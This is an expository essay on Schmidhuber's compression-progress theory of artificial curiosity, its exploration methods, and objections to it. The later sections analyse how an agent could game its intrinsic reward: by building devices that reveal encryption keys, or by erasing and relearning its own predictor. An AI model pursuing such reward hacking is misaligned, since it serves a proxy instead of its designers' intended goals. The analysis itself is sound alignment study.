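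Schmidhuber objected in 2010 that Friston's agents have no incentive to learn anything new and would prefer places where everything is predictable. Friston and colleagues had anticipated this, remarking that astute readers would reply "I should retire to a dark room and cover my ears". Schmidhuber's own agent soon stops getting reward in the dark room, but it leaves only if it expects that it could learn something elsewhere.

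In 2012, Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered that surprise depends on what a creature expects, and that evolution has given animals expectations of food, warmth and movement. Starving in a dark room would therefore be very surprising, in this technical sense, to an animal that expects to be fed.

This answer explains why a hungry animal leaves the room. It is less convincing for an animal that has everything it needs there, unless evolution has also given the animal an expectation of variety. In that case, curiosity is an assumption built into the animal rather than a consequence of minimising surprise. In later versions of the theory, agents choose actions by their expected future free energy, which includes a term that favours actions with high expected information gain. This term makes the agents explore and is close to the reward that Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber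 used in 1995, so the two theories differ much less about exploration than they did in 2010.

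## Whether an agent can foresee what it will learn

The agent receives intrinsic reward only after its predictor has learned something, but the controller has to choose where to look beforehand, so it must forecast how much the predictor will learn. Schmidhuber already relied on such forecasts in the 2006 paper, where he wrote that babies and scientists lose interest in things "predicted to remain unpredictable despite some effort". Forecasting is easy with the coloured boxes because a box's colour indicates how much the agent can learn from it. In most worlds, the controller has to learn from past rewards which signs predict progress.

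Herrmann and Schmidhuber explain why it is hard for an agent to foresee what it will learn. Interest fades as the agent learns, so the controller's own success keeps changing what it is trying to predict. Examples for the controller to learn from are also slow to collect. The agent has to train on data to find out how much it can learn from them, so if a round of training takes an hour, the controller gets only 24 examples a day. The controller also can't tell from the reward which observations in the round produced the progress.

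### Planning for information gain

*Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) showed that an agent that reasons with probabilities can calculate how much it expects to learn. The agent assigns weights to several candidate worlds and measures progress by the information gained when those weights change. It can't know the gain from an action in advance, but it can work out the gain for every possible result and take the average. In the earlier example with two candidate worlds, opening the first red box yields 0.53 bits whether or not it contains a pattern, so the expected gain is also 0.53 bits.

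A good explorer must also consider where an action leads. Sun and colleagues define a "curiosity Q-value", the information an agent can expect from taking action a now and then acting as well as possible for the rest of its τ steps:

q_τ(h, a) = g(a | h) + E_o[ max_a′ q_(τ−1)(hao, a′) ]

Here g(a | h) is the expected gain from the action itself, and hao is the history h extended by the action a and the resulting observation o. The agent calculates these values backwards from its last step, as the ideal planner does for external reward. Sun and colleagues proved that always taking the action with the highest value maximises the information an agent can expect to gain over a fixed lifetime.

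They also found that information gains add up only in expectation. Suppose the agent finds a pattern in the first red box and none in the second. Its weights move from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, then back to 0.5 and 0.5. The two steps bring gains of 0.53 and 0.74 bits, which total 1.27, but the agent ends up as uncertain as it began. It can add up expected gains to plan ahead, but the sum of its past gains doesn't measure how much it has learned.

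The calculation quickly becomes impractical. With n_a actions and n_o possible observations, looking τ steps ahead takes about (n_o × n_a)^τ evaluations. With two actions and ten observations, a machine that makes ten trillion evaluations per second would need about a second to look ten steps ahead and about 330,000 years to look twenty.

Sun and colleagues therefore let the agent plan as if its beliefs would stay the same until the plan was complete. After each real step, the agent updates its beliefs and plans again. This takes far less computation. They proved that the approximate values approach the exact ones if the world has finitely many states, the Markov assumption holds, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

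Sun and colleagues tested this in a world of 60 states. A corridor of 50 states, where every move had a fixed result, connected two clusters of five states, where the results of actions were random. An agent using ordinary Q-learning, with information gain as its reward, stayed in the first cluster because it soon had nothing more to learn from the corridor. An agent moving at random had trouble crossing the corridor. The planner travelled back and forth and gained the most information, especially early on. An agent that looked only one step ahead also moved between the clusters but learned less. These results illustrate the differences more than they measure them, because the paper shows only a single typical run of 4,000 steps.

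Fading interest is less of a problem for this kind of agent, because it can calculate how its interest will fade. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the value of information gain approaches zero as the agent becomes more certain, so that only external reward guides it. However, the total gain can still grow without limit. If an agent measures the change in its beliefs about a coin's bias, its expected total gain rises with the logarithm of the number of tosses, so Sun and colleagues need either a finite lifetime or discounting.

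The approach also assumes that the agent immediately draws every conclusion its data allow, so it can learn only from new observations. But Schmidhuber's compressor can make progress on old data too. To foresee that progress, the agent would have to predict the result of a computation it has not yet run.

### Interest as a forecast

Herrmann and Schmidhuber study this second kind of forecast. Schmidhuber earlier defined interestingness as the rate at which an observer's description of the data is shrinking now, but in *Position* he and Herrmann define it as "expected future compression progress under further engagement".

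Joining the agent's compressed history B and a new object o gives a string, x = Bo. If the object is noise, it adds bits that can't be compressed. If it has a pattern of its own, the agent can compress it. The most interesting objects also help the agent compress its history further, or can be compressed much more by using that history.

The analysis uses a curve, K^r(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x within r steps, plotted against r. For the thousand digits of π in the earlier example, the curve starts at the length of a stored copy, which needs almost no computation, and drops to 500 bits once r is large enough for the 500-bit program to finish. Each drop represents a discovery. The agent has seen the curve up to some limit on r and tries to predict whether it will drop again.

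Herrmann and Schmidhuber count how many strings have a curve of a given shape by using a related curve for two-part descriptions. The first part, the model, describes a set of strings that share some regularity, and the second part picks out x from that set. For a string of 1,000 bits in which every second bit is zero, a short model states the rule and 500 further bits complete the description. Copying one of those bits into the model makes the model one bit longer and the second part one bit shorter, so the total length stays the same. The curve drops when a larger model reduces the total.

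Suppose the curve last dropped at a model size of m̂ bits, and the agent has since examined it up to t bits. The stagnation length is t − m̂.

### Three priors over strings

The chance of another drop depends on which strings the world tends to produce. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three priors:

- The **length prior** depends only on a string's length: L(x) = 2^−(2|x|+2). This is the chance of typing x at random in a code that doubles every bit and adds a two-bit end marker.
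- The **algorithmic prior** is the chance of typing a program that outputs x: M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over all such programs p.
- The **speed prior** also favours short programs, but halves a program's contribution each time its running time doubles: S(x) = Σ_i Σ 2^−(i+|p|), where the inner sum covers programs p that output x after 2^(i−|p|) steps.

The length prior gives the same probability, 2^−2002, to 1,000 bits of a repeated pattern and to a particular sequence of 1,000 coin tosses. If a 70-bit program prints the pattern, the algorithmic prior gives the pattern a probability of at least 2^−70 and the coin tosses only about 2^−1000.

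Herrmann and Schmidhuber proved that under both of these priors, the chance of a further drop is roughly 2^−(t−m̂), so each additional bit of stagnation halves it. This happens because late drops leave less room for randomness. If a string's shortest description has k bits and its last drop comes at a model size of m, the remaining k − m bits can take almost any values, which allows about 2^(k−m) different strings.

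Suppose an agent's best description so far of a 1,000-bit string is 600 bits long, and the last drop in description length came at a model size of 100 bits. If there are no more drops, 500 bits are free, which allows about 2^500 strings. If the agent has examined models of up to 120 bits, only about 2^481 strings have a further drop ahead. All these strings are equally likely under the length prior, so the chance of another drop is about 2^−19, or one in 524,000.

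The table applies the same counting formulas to three stagnation lengths and leaves out their error terms.

| Stagnation length | Chance of a drop, length prior | Chance of a drop, algorithmic prior | Expected saving, length prior | Expected saving, algorithmic prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.2% | 49% | 0.004 bits | 120 bits |
| 20 bits | 0.0002% | 0.09% | 0.000004 bits | 0.2 bits |
| 30 bits | 0.0000002% | 0.00009% | 0.000000004 bits | 0.0002 bits |

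The algorithmic prior predicts much larger savings than the length prior because it gives more probability to strings with short descriptions. At a stagnation length of 20 bits, a further drop would save an average of about 240 bits under the algorithmic prior, but only two under the length prior. When the probability of a drop is included, the expected saving is about 57,000 times larger under the algorithmic prior.

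Under the speed prior, the chance of another drop in description length is close to zero. A late drop needs a program that runs for an enormous time, and this prior gives such programs almost no weight. Using it amounts to assuming that the agent would already have found any shorter description that existed.

Under the length and algorithmic priors, about 99.9% of the remaining chance of another discovery lies within the next ten bits of model size. An agent that trusted these results would work a little longer on whatever had most recently yielded a discovery and then move on. It would give little weight to the size or number of earlier discoveries.

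### What the theorems leave open

The error terms can be larger than the effect. The theorems give each probability only to within a factor of 2^O(log n), where n is the length of the string. For a string of 1,000 bits, log₂ n is about 10, so even if the constant in O(log n) is one, the true probability could be about a thousand times higher or lower. A stagnation length of 10 bits is then almost uninformative. The theorems are informative only when the stagnation length is much greater than log n.

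Stagnation length is measured in bits, not time. Herrmann and Schmidhuber convert a model size of i bits into a running time with the Busy Beaver function BB(i), the longest that any program of i bits can run before it halts. This function grows faster than any computable function, so no general procedure can calculate it. An agent that has worked on a problem for a year without success therefore can't tell how many bits of stagnation the year represents, which may be less than one. The curve also limits only the program's running time, not the time the agent needs to find the program.

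Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore tested whether the same trend appears at realistic running times. They chose three very simple systems, each of which can carry out any computation in its unlimited form, and ran every program up to a certain size for up to 100,000 steps. A 2-tag system repeatedly deletes the first two symbols of a word and adds new ones at the end. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, like rules 15, 30 and 54 earlier, and they ran it on a ring of 512 cells. Brainfuck is a programming language with eight instructions, of which they used seven.

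| System | Largest programs | Number of programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2-tag systems | Rules with 13 symbols in total | About 120 million |
| Rule 110 | 25 bits | About 34 million |
| Brainfuck | 11 instructions | About 2.3 billion |

Many outputs came from several programs with different running times, so each output had its own curve of description length against steps. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank towards zero as more steps passed since the last drop in description length. The average was largest under the algorithmic prior. Results under the speed prior were less pessimistic than in the theory, because real running times are far shorter than those of the Busy Beaver function.

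These results support the trend for ordinary running times, but only on a very small scale. Programs this short allow only small savings, and any drop that would come after 100,000 steps counts as no drop. Neither the theorems nor the experiments cover a neural network learning from video, although Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect a well-calibrated learner to stay close to the ideal curve.

A more basic objection is that the forecast ignores content. An agent that has never opened a certain red box has no learning curve for what is inside, so it predicts its progress from the box's colour. Herrmann and Schmidhuber answer that using content means choosing a better prior. An experienced agent might expect a mathematical proof to keep yielding discoveries and a noisy recording to stop yielding them early. This is reasonable, but the forecast then depends mostly on priors the agent has learned,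 and the theorems do not cover how to learn them.

The three priors may also be wrong for the worlds where curiosity is most useful. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that an observer can keep finding new regularities in living things, the weather and the Mandelbrot set at every level of detail. If so, a long record of discoveries would be a good reason to expect more, even after a pause. They do not yet know how to define a prior that favours such objects.

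### Choosing goals by recent progress

Practical agents usually avoid these questions by assuming that recent progress will continue. Many choose among goals, such as "grow a plant", and measure progress on each goal by how their success rate changes. This is hard with thousands of goals. Testing the agent regularly on all of them takes too long, while updating the success rates only for goals it practises misses cases where practice on one goal improves another.

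Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, let a language model estimate its own chance of success on each goal from the goal's description. The agent compares this estimate with that of an earlier version of the estimator:

progress(g) = | estimated success now − estimated success earlier |

The agent usually picks goals in proportion to this number and sometimes picks one at random. Because the number is an absolute value, the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting. The model represents similar goals in similar ways, so success at one raises its estimate for others.

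The agent was tested in a text game with 25,000 goals. Of these, 80% were impossible and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore, the hardest kind. After 500,000 attempts, the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time in all four categories of possible goals. No other method achieved this without expert groupings of the goals. On goals the agent had never seen, its estimates were off by 0.11 on average, but by 0.30 for carnivores. An agent with expert groupings learned faster because one group contained all the impossible goals. Gaven and colleagues used a small language model and caution against applying their results to real-world settings.

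Herrmann and Schmidhuber contrast such methods with their own result, in which how recently progress occurred matters far more than how large it was. The difference is smaller in practice than this contrast suggests, because a measure of recent change also falls to zero after a long period without progress.

A more serious weakness is that recent progress is zero for every goal the agent has never achieved, whether it is about to succeed or never will. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, add that even with a perfect forecast of progress on each goal, choosing the goal with the most expected progress is sure to be best only if all goals matter equally and practice on one affects neither the others nor later learning. Schmidhuber's utility includes later learning because it sums reward over the agent's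 whole life, but these goal selectors use a shorter horizon.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

Some things are easy to learn but hardly worth learning. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware in slightly new ways. They argue that language models have absorbed human ideas of what is interesting from their training text. Their agent prefers goals on which it is making progress, but a language model first labels each goal as interesting or boring, and a boring label makes the agent a thousand times less likely to practise that goal.

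They tested this in Crafter, a simple survival game, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones such as collecting more logs, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| Result in Crafter | Random choice | Recent progress | Recent progress and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
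| Interesting and boring tasks learned, out of 105 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Average success rate on these 105 tasks | 3% | 42% | 56% |

The agent even learned more of the boring tasks, although it rarely practised them. The language model's labels were nearly as useful as a perfect set supplied by the researchers. However, most of the boring tasks were obvious repetitions, so the model mainly had to detect when one task resembled another. A follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also uses a language model to generate the tasks, then compares each one with the most similar tasks already in its archive.

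Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, tested how far language models share human interests. 175 people played a game with six potions whose recipes were unknown, choosing freely which potion to attempt over 144 rounds, with no payment for learning recipes. The people explored gradually and in different ways. Most of the five language models either kept repeating one recipe that worked or performed surprisingly poorly, and runs of the same model varied little. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to imagine themselves as the students in the study, helped only a little. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and Molinaro and colleagues measured what the models chose for themselves, which is not quite the same as judging what people would find interesting.

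Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that even a perfect model of human interest could mislead a machine, because the machine may learn nothing from something that teaches a person. They add that current language models have no special insight into what they could still learn.

A language model can, however, forecast a particular learner's progress instead of judging human interest, though such forecasts are difficult. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two machine-learning solutions would do better before anyone ran them. The models were right 61.5% of the time when given a verified analysis of the data, compared with 50% for guessing.

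Pappalardo and colleagues give a language model a description of the learner and its goals before training begins. The model estimates which goals would help with which others, and what the learner should be able to do before practising each one. During training, their method combines these forecasts with measured progress. They tested it on 256 goals in the game Craftax. When the learner had to master a single target goal, the method made substantial progress on some targets where choosing goals to practise by recent progress alone achieved little or nothing. Across all the goals, the benefit was modest for a learner limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse learned behaviours as building blocks.

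## The objection from encrypted and pseudorandom data

Critics have objected since 2009 that Schmidhuber's agent would spend its life with devices built to supply compression progress. Such a device might print a million random-looking bits and then a short key that makes them easy to describe. An agent that knows how the device works can be nearly certain of a large gain in compression every time, and may have no reason to prefer astronomy or music.

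The device relies on encryption. A cipher uses a secret string of bits, the key, to scramble a message, and anyone who has the key can quickly recover the original. Without the key, the output of a good cipher looks like a series of coin tosses, even if the message consists of a million zeros. The objection runs as follows:

1. The agent's only goal is to maximise the number of bits its compressor saves over its lifetime.
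2. The compressor has limited computing power, so it cannot tell encrypted zeros from noise and has to store every bit.
3. Once it has the key, it can replace nearly all of these bits with a short description.
4. A device can produce new random keys at almost no cost.
5. The agent therefore does best by building such devices and watching them.
6. Hardly anyone would find this interesting or worthwhile.

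In this scenario, the bits come from a short program, and the agent finds a shorter description of them without tampering with its sensors or its reward. This makes the objection awkward for the theory, because the agent is behaving as the theory prescribes.

The device has to generate the key at random and keep it hidden until the agent has stored the data. If the agent chose the key itself, the choice would be part of its history, and the agent could predict the encrypted stream from the start.

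### A million encrypted zeros

Suppose the agent at first needs about 1,000,000 bits to store the encrypted zeros. Once it has the key, it can instead store the 128-bit key, a 5,000-bit decryption program and the number of zeros, which takes about 20 bits. The total is roughly 5,150 bits, so its reward is the saving of about 995,000 bits.

The device then picks a new key and starts again. The agent already has the decryption program, so once the key arrives it can encode the second stream in only about 150 bits, and the reward rises to almost 1,000,000. The table compares the device with other sources that deliver a million bits per round.

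| What the agent observes | Reward in the first round | Reward in each later round |
|---|---|---|
| Plain zeros | about 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Coin tosses | 0 | 0 |
| Encrypted zeros without the key | 0 | 0 |
| A new key, then encrypted zeros | about 995,000 | 0 |
| Encrypted zeros, then a new key | about 995,000 | about 1,000,000 |

The last two rows differ only in the order of events. If the key comes first, an agent that has learned to decrypt can predict the whole stream, so no further compression is possible. If the key comes last, the agent has already encoded the data at full length by the time it receives the key.

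A law of nature brings no more reward once the agent has learned it, but each new key makes the zeros unpredictable again. After 100 rounds, the agent has earned nearly 100 million bits of reward, while its shortest description of everything the device printed has grown to about 20,000 bits.

It is also hard for any other activity to yield more reward. The lifetime sum of rewards cannot exceed the number of bits in storage at the start plus the number needed to store the data as it arrives. An agent needs no more than about one bit to store each bit it observes, unless its predictor makes confident mistakes. The device therefore yields more than 99.9% of the possible reward at a given rate of observation. A telescope might deliver data just as fast, but much of it would be noise, and much of the rest would follow laws the agent already knows.

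The key has to be much shorter than the message. Ciphers that use a key as long as the message are of no use here, because storing a million-bit key takes as much space as storing the scrambled zeros.

In one respect the device is just an efficient version of Schmidhuber's red boxes, since his agent would keep opening red boxes if a factory made an endless supply of them. Another part of the objection is that the patterns may not be worth knowing.

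The same holds if interest is treated as a forecast. Herrmann and Schmidhuber want AI systems to identify in advance which data or tasks hold the potential for progress, which they consider a bottleneck on the way to self-improving systems. On such a forecast, an encrypted stream would score very high while the agent was waiting for the key, but a stream that looked exactly the same would score zero if its key no longer existed.

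### Where the objection comes from

Looks credits the objection to Steve Rayhawk, who raised it with him privately in 2009. Rayhawk used a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that expands a random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. In his example, an agent stores 2ⁿ bits of the generator's output, then gets access to the n-bit seed. It can now store the seed and the generator instead of the output. A 30-bit seed would save about a billion bits, and longer seeds would make the saving arbitrarily large.

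Rayhawk's 30-bit seed, however, has only about a billion possible values, so an agent that can store a billion bits can probably try them all. Checking each seed against the first 50 bits of the sequence takes at most about 50 times as many steps as reading the sequence once. The agent could then compress the data without being given the seed. Encryption avoids this problem because the length of the key does not depend on the length of the message. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, even if the message has only a million bits.

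Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised the encryption version of the objection with Schmidhuber. He asked about it from the audience at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of technology, in New York in October 2009. He retold the exchange in a 2016 talk at Stanford University, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. By his account, the way to maximize Schmidhuber's goal is to build something that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

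In another version, from an online discussion of Schmidhuber's idea of beauty, the agent must find the key itself. The data is a few terabytes of random-looking output from AES, a standard cipher with keys of at least 128 bits. Only the first k bits of the key are random, and the rest are zero. If k is 50, an agent that tests ten trillion keys per second finds the right one in under two minutes and saves about eight trillion bits per terabyte. Someone could then choose another key and repeat the process forever.

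This version fits Schmidhuber's account of discovery more closely, because the agent finds the hidden regularity itself. It also rules out the reply that being told a secret is not learning. The problem that remains is that the agent, rewarded for solving a puzzle, would keep solving the same one a billion times.

### What Schmidhuber proposed in 2009

According to Yudkowsky, Schmidhuber proposed "increasing the compression of environmental data" as the only goal an AI needs. *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, reports that Schmidhuber called the gain in compression the best and most moral utility function for an AI. It adds that he supported this claim with examples from science and art.

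Both accounts come from the critic's side, and neither includes Schmidhuber's answer. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a list of the conference's talks, links to an audio recording of his lecture but no transcript. In *Singularity Summit 2009*, Razib Khan called the lecture probably his favourite and praised Schmidhuber's humour and aplomb. Khan said it was about novelty and patterns, but did not mention a moral goal for AI or Yudkowsky's question.

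Schmidhuber made a weaker claim in his writings from that time. In the abstract of his 2008 paper, which he revised six months before the conference, he presents compression progress as a drive that motivates infants, mathematicians, artists and artificial systems. His general formula combines this drive with external reward. He may well have said something stronger on stage, but the claim that compression progress should be an AI's only goal rests on Yudkowsky's memory of the lecture.

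Schmidhuber has no known published reply to the objection. He probably knew of it by 2010, since Looks thanks both him and Rayhawk for discussing the matter. The replies below therefore come from Looks or from the theory's definitions.

### Counting running time

Looks points out that the objection depends on how the agent measures a program's complexity and on which programs it can find. He starts with an agent that counts only a program's length and can use any program whose loops have limits fixed in advance. Such an agent gains almost nothing from learning the seed, because a short program can produce the sequence without being given it. The program stores a short piece from the beginning of the sequence, tries every possible seed until one reproduces that piece, and then prints the whole sequence.

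The same program works for the encrypted zeros. The agent stores the first 150 bits of the stream, which are enough to identify the key, since the chance that a wrong key also fits them is about one in four million. It adds the 5,000-bit decryption program, 20 bits for the number of zeros and perhaps 100 bits for the instruction to try every key. The total is 5,270 bits, compared with 5,150 if the agent has the key, so the key now saves 120 bits instead of nearly a million.

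Looks then considers the measure in which halving the running time counts as much as saving one bit. Printing a sequence of 2ⁿ bits takes about 2ⁿ steps, which adds n bits to the total whether or not the agent knows the seed. Searching for the seed raises the time to about n × 2ⁿ steps, which adds only log₂ n more bits, or about five for a 30-bit seed.

The difference is larger for the encrypted zeros, because trying all the keys takes far longer than printing a million bits. If each key takes about 1,000 steps to test, the search takes 2¹³⁸ steps and adds 138 bits to the total. Decrypting the stream with a known key might take ten million steps, which adds 23 bits.

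| How the agent describes the stream | Cost without the key | Cost with the key | Bits saved by the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot search for the key | 1,000,000 | 5,150 | 994,850 |
| It can search, and running time is free | 5,270 | 5,150 | 120 |
| It can search, and running time adds its logarithm | 5,408 | 5,173 | 235 |

The last two rows assume that the agent has the search program and knows that it works. An agent that tries ten trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁸ years to try them all, or nearly 80 million times the age of the universe. If it knew how the device worked, it could write the search program at once, but it could never finish running it. Schmidhuber's agent tests a predictor by running it on the history, so in practice it would still need a million bits to encode the stream until it received the key.

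Looks reaches the same conclusion. He notes that the theory is meant for agents with limited computing power, which cannot search through the seeds. An agent powerful enough to be immune would already compress almost everything it saw nearly as far as possible, and would have little use for a reward that guides learning.

A strict time limit on each prediction, which Schmidhuber suggests for practical agents, makes the problem worse. Decrypting with a known key fits within the limit, but searching for the key does not. The agent also can't count on better hardware to break the cipher by brute force. Bruce Schneier, in a 1999 essay he quotes in *The Doghouse*, judged AES keys of 128 bits or more to be far longer than needed for the foreseeable future. If an agent found a mathematical shortcut against one cipher, it would lose that source of reward, but it could switch to a cipher it couldn't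 break.

The objection also fails for very weak agents, because they cannot use the key. Using it requires running a decryption program or something equivalent, which the predictors that Schmidhuber built in 1991 and 1995 could not do. Encrypted data would therefore have been boring to them even with the key. The objection applies to agents that can use a cipher but cannot break it, which includes any ordinary computer with the right software.

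### Rewarding only a better method of compression

The definition of the reward allows a more promising reply. The effect of the second key's arrival depends on what counts as the predictor.

If the compressor is a program that reproduces this particular history, the old program contains the second stream bit by bit. The new program replaces the stream with a short description, and the agent earns a reward of almost a million bits. The objection succeeds against this reading, which fits Schmidhuber's formulas from 2007 and 2008.

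Schaul and colleagues instead treat a compressor as a general method for shortening data. In the first round, the agent might learn a method that tries any 128-bit string following a random-looking stretch as a key. When the second key arrives, this old method already compresses the second stream. The new method does no better, so the reward is zero. The agent gets bored after one round, much as a person might, because the later keys teach it nothing about how to compress.

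Under this reading, however, an agent would also earn nothing for some discoveries that Schmidhuber wants to reward. An agent that tries all programs up to a certain length could discover a new law of physics without changing its method, and it would earn nothing for the law. An astronomer who finds a planet with a familiar technique would earn nothing either.

The agent could also get around the restriction by varying the trick. One device might print the key backwards, another might hide it in every third bit, and a third might use a new cipher. The method would learn something small from each variation and save a million bits. The agent would eventually learn to handle whole families of tricks and have to look for stranger ones, so the reward would no longer be effortless, but it would still be far out of proportion to what the agent had learned.

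### Weighting data by importance

Looks proposes keeping the theory but giving different data different weights. Bits the agent saves on books or images of human faces would count, while bits saved on a pseudorandom sequence would be worth nothing. He calls this weighted compression progress and describes it as somewhat less elegant but perhaps more practical.

He thinks it also describes people better. People care a great deal about faces and personal relationships, and he argues that even music and mathematics are worth compressing because they grow out of bodily experience. On this view, compression progress explains why we enjoy learning about things we already care about, but not why we care about them.

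Adding weights changes Schmidhuber's theory considerably. In the 2007 paper, Schmidhuber calls all of an agent's data "holy". His agent needs no advance list of important subjects, because it is supposed to find where to look by following its own progress. With weights, the designer has to decide much of that for the agent.

The weights are also difficult to define. If they depended on how the data look on arrival, with a weight of zero for anything resembling noise, the agent would get no reward for deciphering an intercepted letter or for finding the law behind measurements that had always looked random. Schmidhuber counts such cases among the best examples of discovery.

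One could instead base the weights on what the data turn out to be. The agent could then have a device encrypt a book already stored in its history. If the book has five million bits, the encrypted copy takes about five million bits to encode when it arrives. Once the agent receives the key, it can encode the copy using only the key and a reference to the original, perhaps 200 bits in all. It receives nearly the full reward for compressing a book, and it can repeat the process with another key.

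Another rule could exclude books the agent has already read, but the agent might then turn to books that differ from them by a few words. Arbital describes this as a general pattern: penalizing one unwanted option often makes a similar option the new best choice. The rule might still be good enough for a weak agent that would never think of encrypting its books.

### Measuring information gain instead

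Perhaps the problem is measuring reward by the number of bits saved. The agent learns only the 128-bit key, yet it receives a reward of almost a million bits. A reward based on information gain, the change in the agent's probabilities, would count only the key. If the agent considers all 2¹²⁸ keys equally likely and then learns which one is right, its information gain is exactly 128 bits, however long the message is.

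This removes the multiplication by about 7,800 in the example. An agent rewarded this way has no reason to prefer encrypted data to any other source of 128 unknown bits. An ideal reasoner would gain these bits before the device revealed the key, because the beginning of the stream already identifies the key.

But the reward still does not fade, because each new device has a new key worth another 128 bits. Whether the agent gets this reward depends on what it assigns probabilities to. The 1995 agent of Storck and colleagues estimated how often each result occurs, so it would soon learn that all keys are equally common and stop getting the reward. An agent that assigns probabilities to particular facts, such as which key is inside device number 57, would never run out of facts to learn.

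Encryption would be a waste of time for an agent rewarded for information gain, because it could instead read memory chips filled with random bits and gain a million bits of information from each million-bit chip. Compression progress gives no reward for this, because the contents of the chips have no shorter description. The two measures are therefore vulnerable to different tricks, but both can reward an agent for collecting things that hardly anyone wants to know.

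### Human interest and the goals of machines

People have used the objection to support two conclusions, either of which could be true without the other: that Schmidhuber's theory misdescribes what people find interesting, and that compression progress would be a bad choice as the only goal of an AI.

Looks concludes that humans aren't interested in everything the definition counts as interesting. The case of the million zeros is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Schmidhuber's definition depends on the observer and a human brain can't decrypt AES. Someone who watches a screen of noise and then reads the key doesn't compress anything, so the theory correctly predicts that they will be bored. If a computer decrypts the noise for them, it saves bits in the computer, not in their head.

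A fair test needs a cipher that people can solve themselves, such as one that shifts every letter of a message by the same number of places in the alphabet. A shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". Many people would probably enjoy solving the first such message. By the tenth, with a different shift each time, most would find it tedious, although each message still turns from nonsense into readable text. If the reward depended only on the bits saved on each message, the pleasure should hardly fade, but if it depended on improvements in the method of solving them, the pleasure should disappear about when it actually does. The example therefore counts against the first reading of the theory and slightly in favour of the second.

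The conclusion about machines does not depend on facts about human boredom. Arbital states it in terms of a proposed goal, U, and what we actually value, V. A designer compares the options that come to mind and finds that science and art score highest on U. Since they also score highly on V, the designer concludes that an AI with goal U would be good. But the AI chooses from a larger set of options. If that set includes one that scores higher on U and much lower on V, such as the encryption device, a capable AI will choose it.

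To defend compression progress as an AI's only goal, one would therefore have to show that nothing the AI could do improves compression more than science does. The device makes that very hard to believe. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* suggests, as a guess about psychology, that people overlook this requirement because they stop looking once they have found one good way to reach a goal. The argument about the device doesn't depend on that guess.

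None of this shows that compression progress is worthless. Arbital compares it to apple pie. A universe containing only apple pie would have little value, but that doesn't make apple pie bad. An AI rewarded for compression progress could do much good science, provided that something else also influenced its choices.

Simply adding external reward may not solve the problem. In the earlier example of the robot that needs petrol, the designer could count each saved bit as only a thousandth of a litre, but one round with the encryption device would still be worth almost 1,000 litres. The robot would refuel often enough to stay alive and spend the rest of its time watching the device. A daily limit on intrinsic reward would stop the device from crowding out everything else, but the robot would probably still use it to reach the limit, because it is a quicker and more reliable source of reward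 than science.

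## Whether the agent can earn reward without learning about the world

An agent with an encryption device still has to take in new data for every reward. It could avoid this by damaging and then repairing its own predictor, or by writing its own observations. Either way, it could earn intrinsic reward without learning anything about its surroundings.

### Forgetting and relearning

Suppose the predictor has learned a pattern that shortens the description of the agent's history by 500 bits. The agent somehow erases the pattern from the predictor, which then relearns it from the stored data. The agent's reward depends on how the designer calculates it from changes in description length.

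| Rule | Reward for forgetting | Reward for relearning | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed difference | −500 | 500 | 0 |
| Gains only | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Size of any change | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Schmidhuber's papers contain versions of all three rules. The 1990 agent used an even weaker rule, which rewarded prediction error itself, so a damaged predictor would keep producing reward even if it was never repaired.

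One of his two methods from 1991 uses the signed drop in the estimated error. The other uses the absolute value of the expected change in the predictor's output, so the agent earns reward when the predictor gets worse as well as when it gets better. This second method has some protection against repeated forgetting and relearning, because a separate network forecasts the average change. If that network can't predict whether forgetting or relearning comes next, the two changes cancel out and the reward is zero. If the agent always forgets in one room and relearns in another, the network can predict which will happen, and the agent earns reward in both rooms.

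The relative entropy of 1995 is never negative, so it has the same weakness. In the earlier example of two red boxes whose contents cancelled each other out, the agent still gained 1.27 bits. If resetting the weights counted as learning, the agent could collect this amount every round. The betting modules of 1997 have no incentive to forget, since a module that forgets loses its bets to the other.

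The 2008 paper is ambiguous. In the main text, Schmidhuber tells the designer to issue reward whenever the compressor learns to save bits, which reads like the second rule, but the signed difference appears only in the appendix. A programmer who followed the main text literally would build an agent that can gain reward by forgetting.

### Two gaps in the signed rule

The zero in the table assumes that no data arrive between the damage and the repair. If the agent that has compressed 1,000 bits of a repeated pattern to 70 forgets the pattern, the storage it needs rises to 1,000 bits and it loses 930 bits of reward. It then watches another 1,000 bits of the same pattern, which it has to store in full. When it relearns the pattern, the storage falls from 2,000 bits to 70 and it earns 1,930. Its net reward is 1,000 bits for this round and another 1,000 for the next, whereas an agent that had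 kept its knowledge would have earned nothing from the same data.

This follows from the lifetime sum, in which new data have a higher arrival cost when the agent knows less. The reward lost by damaging the predictor and the reward gained by repairing it reliably cancel out only if the test data stay fixed, as in Mittal and Gupta's scheme. Schmidhuber compares the old and new predictors on the same data, but the data grow from one comparison to the next.

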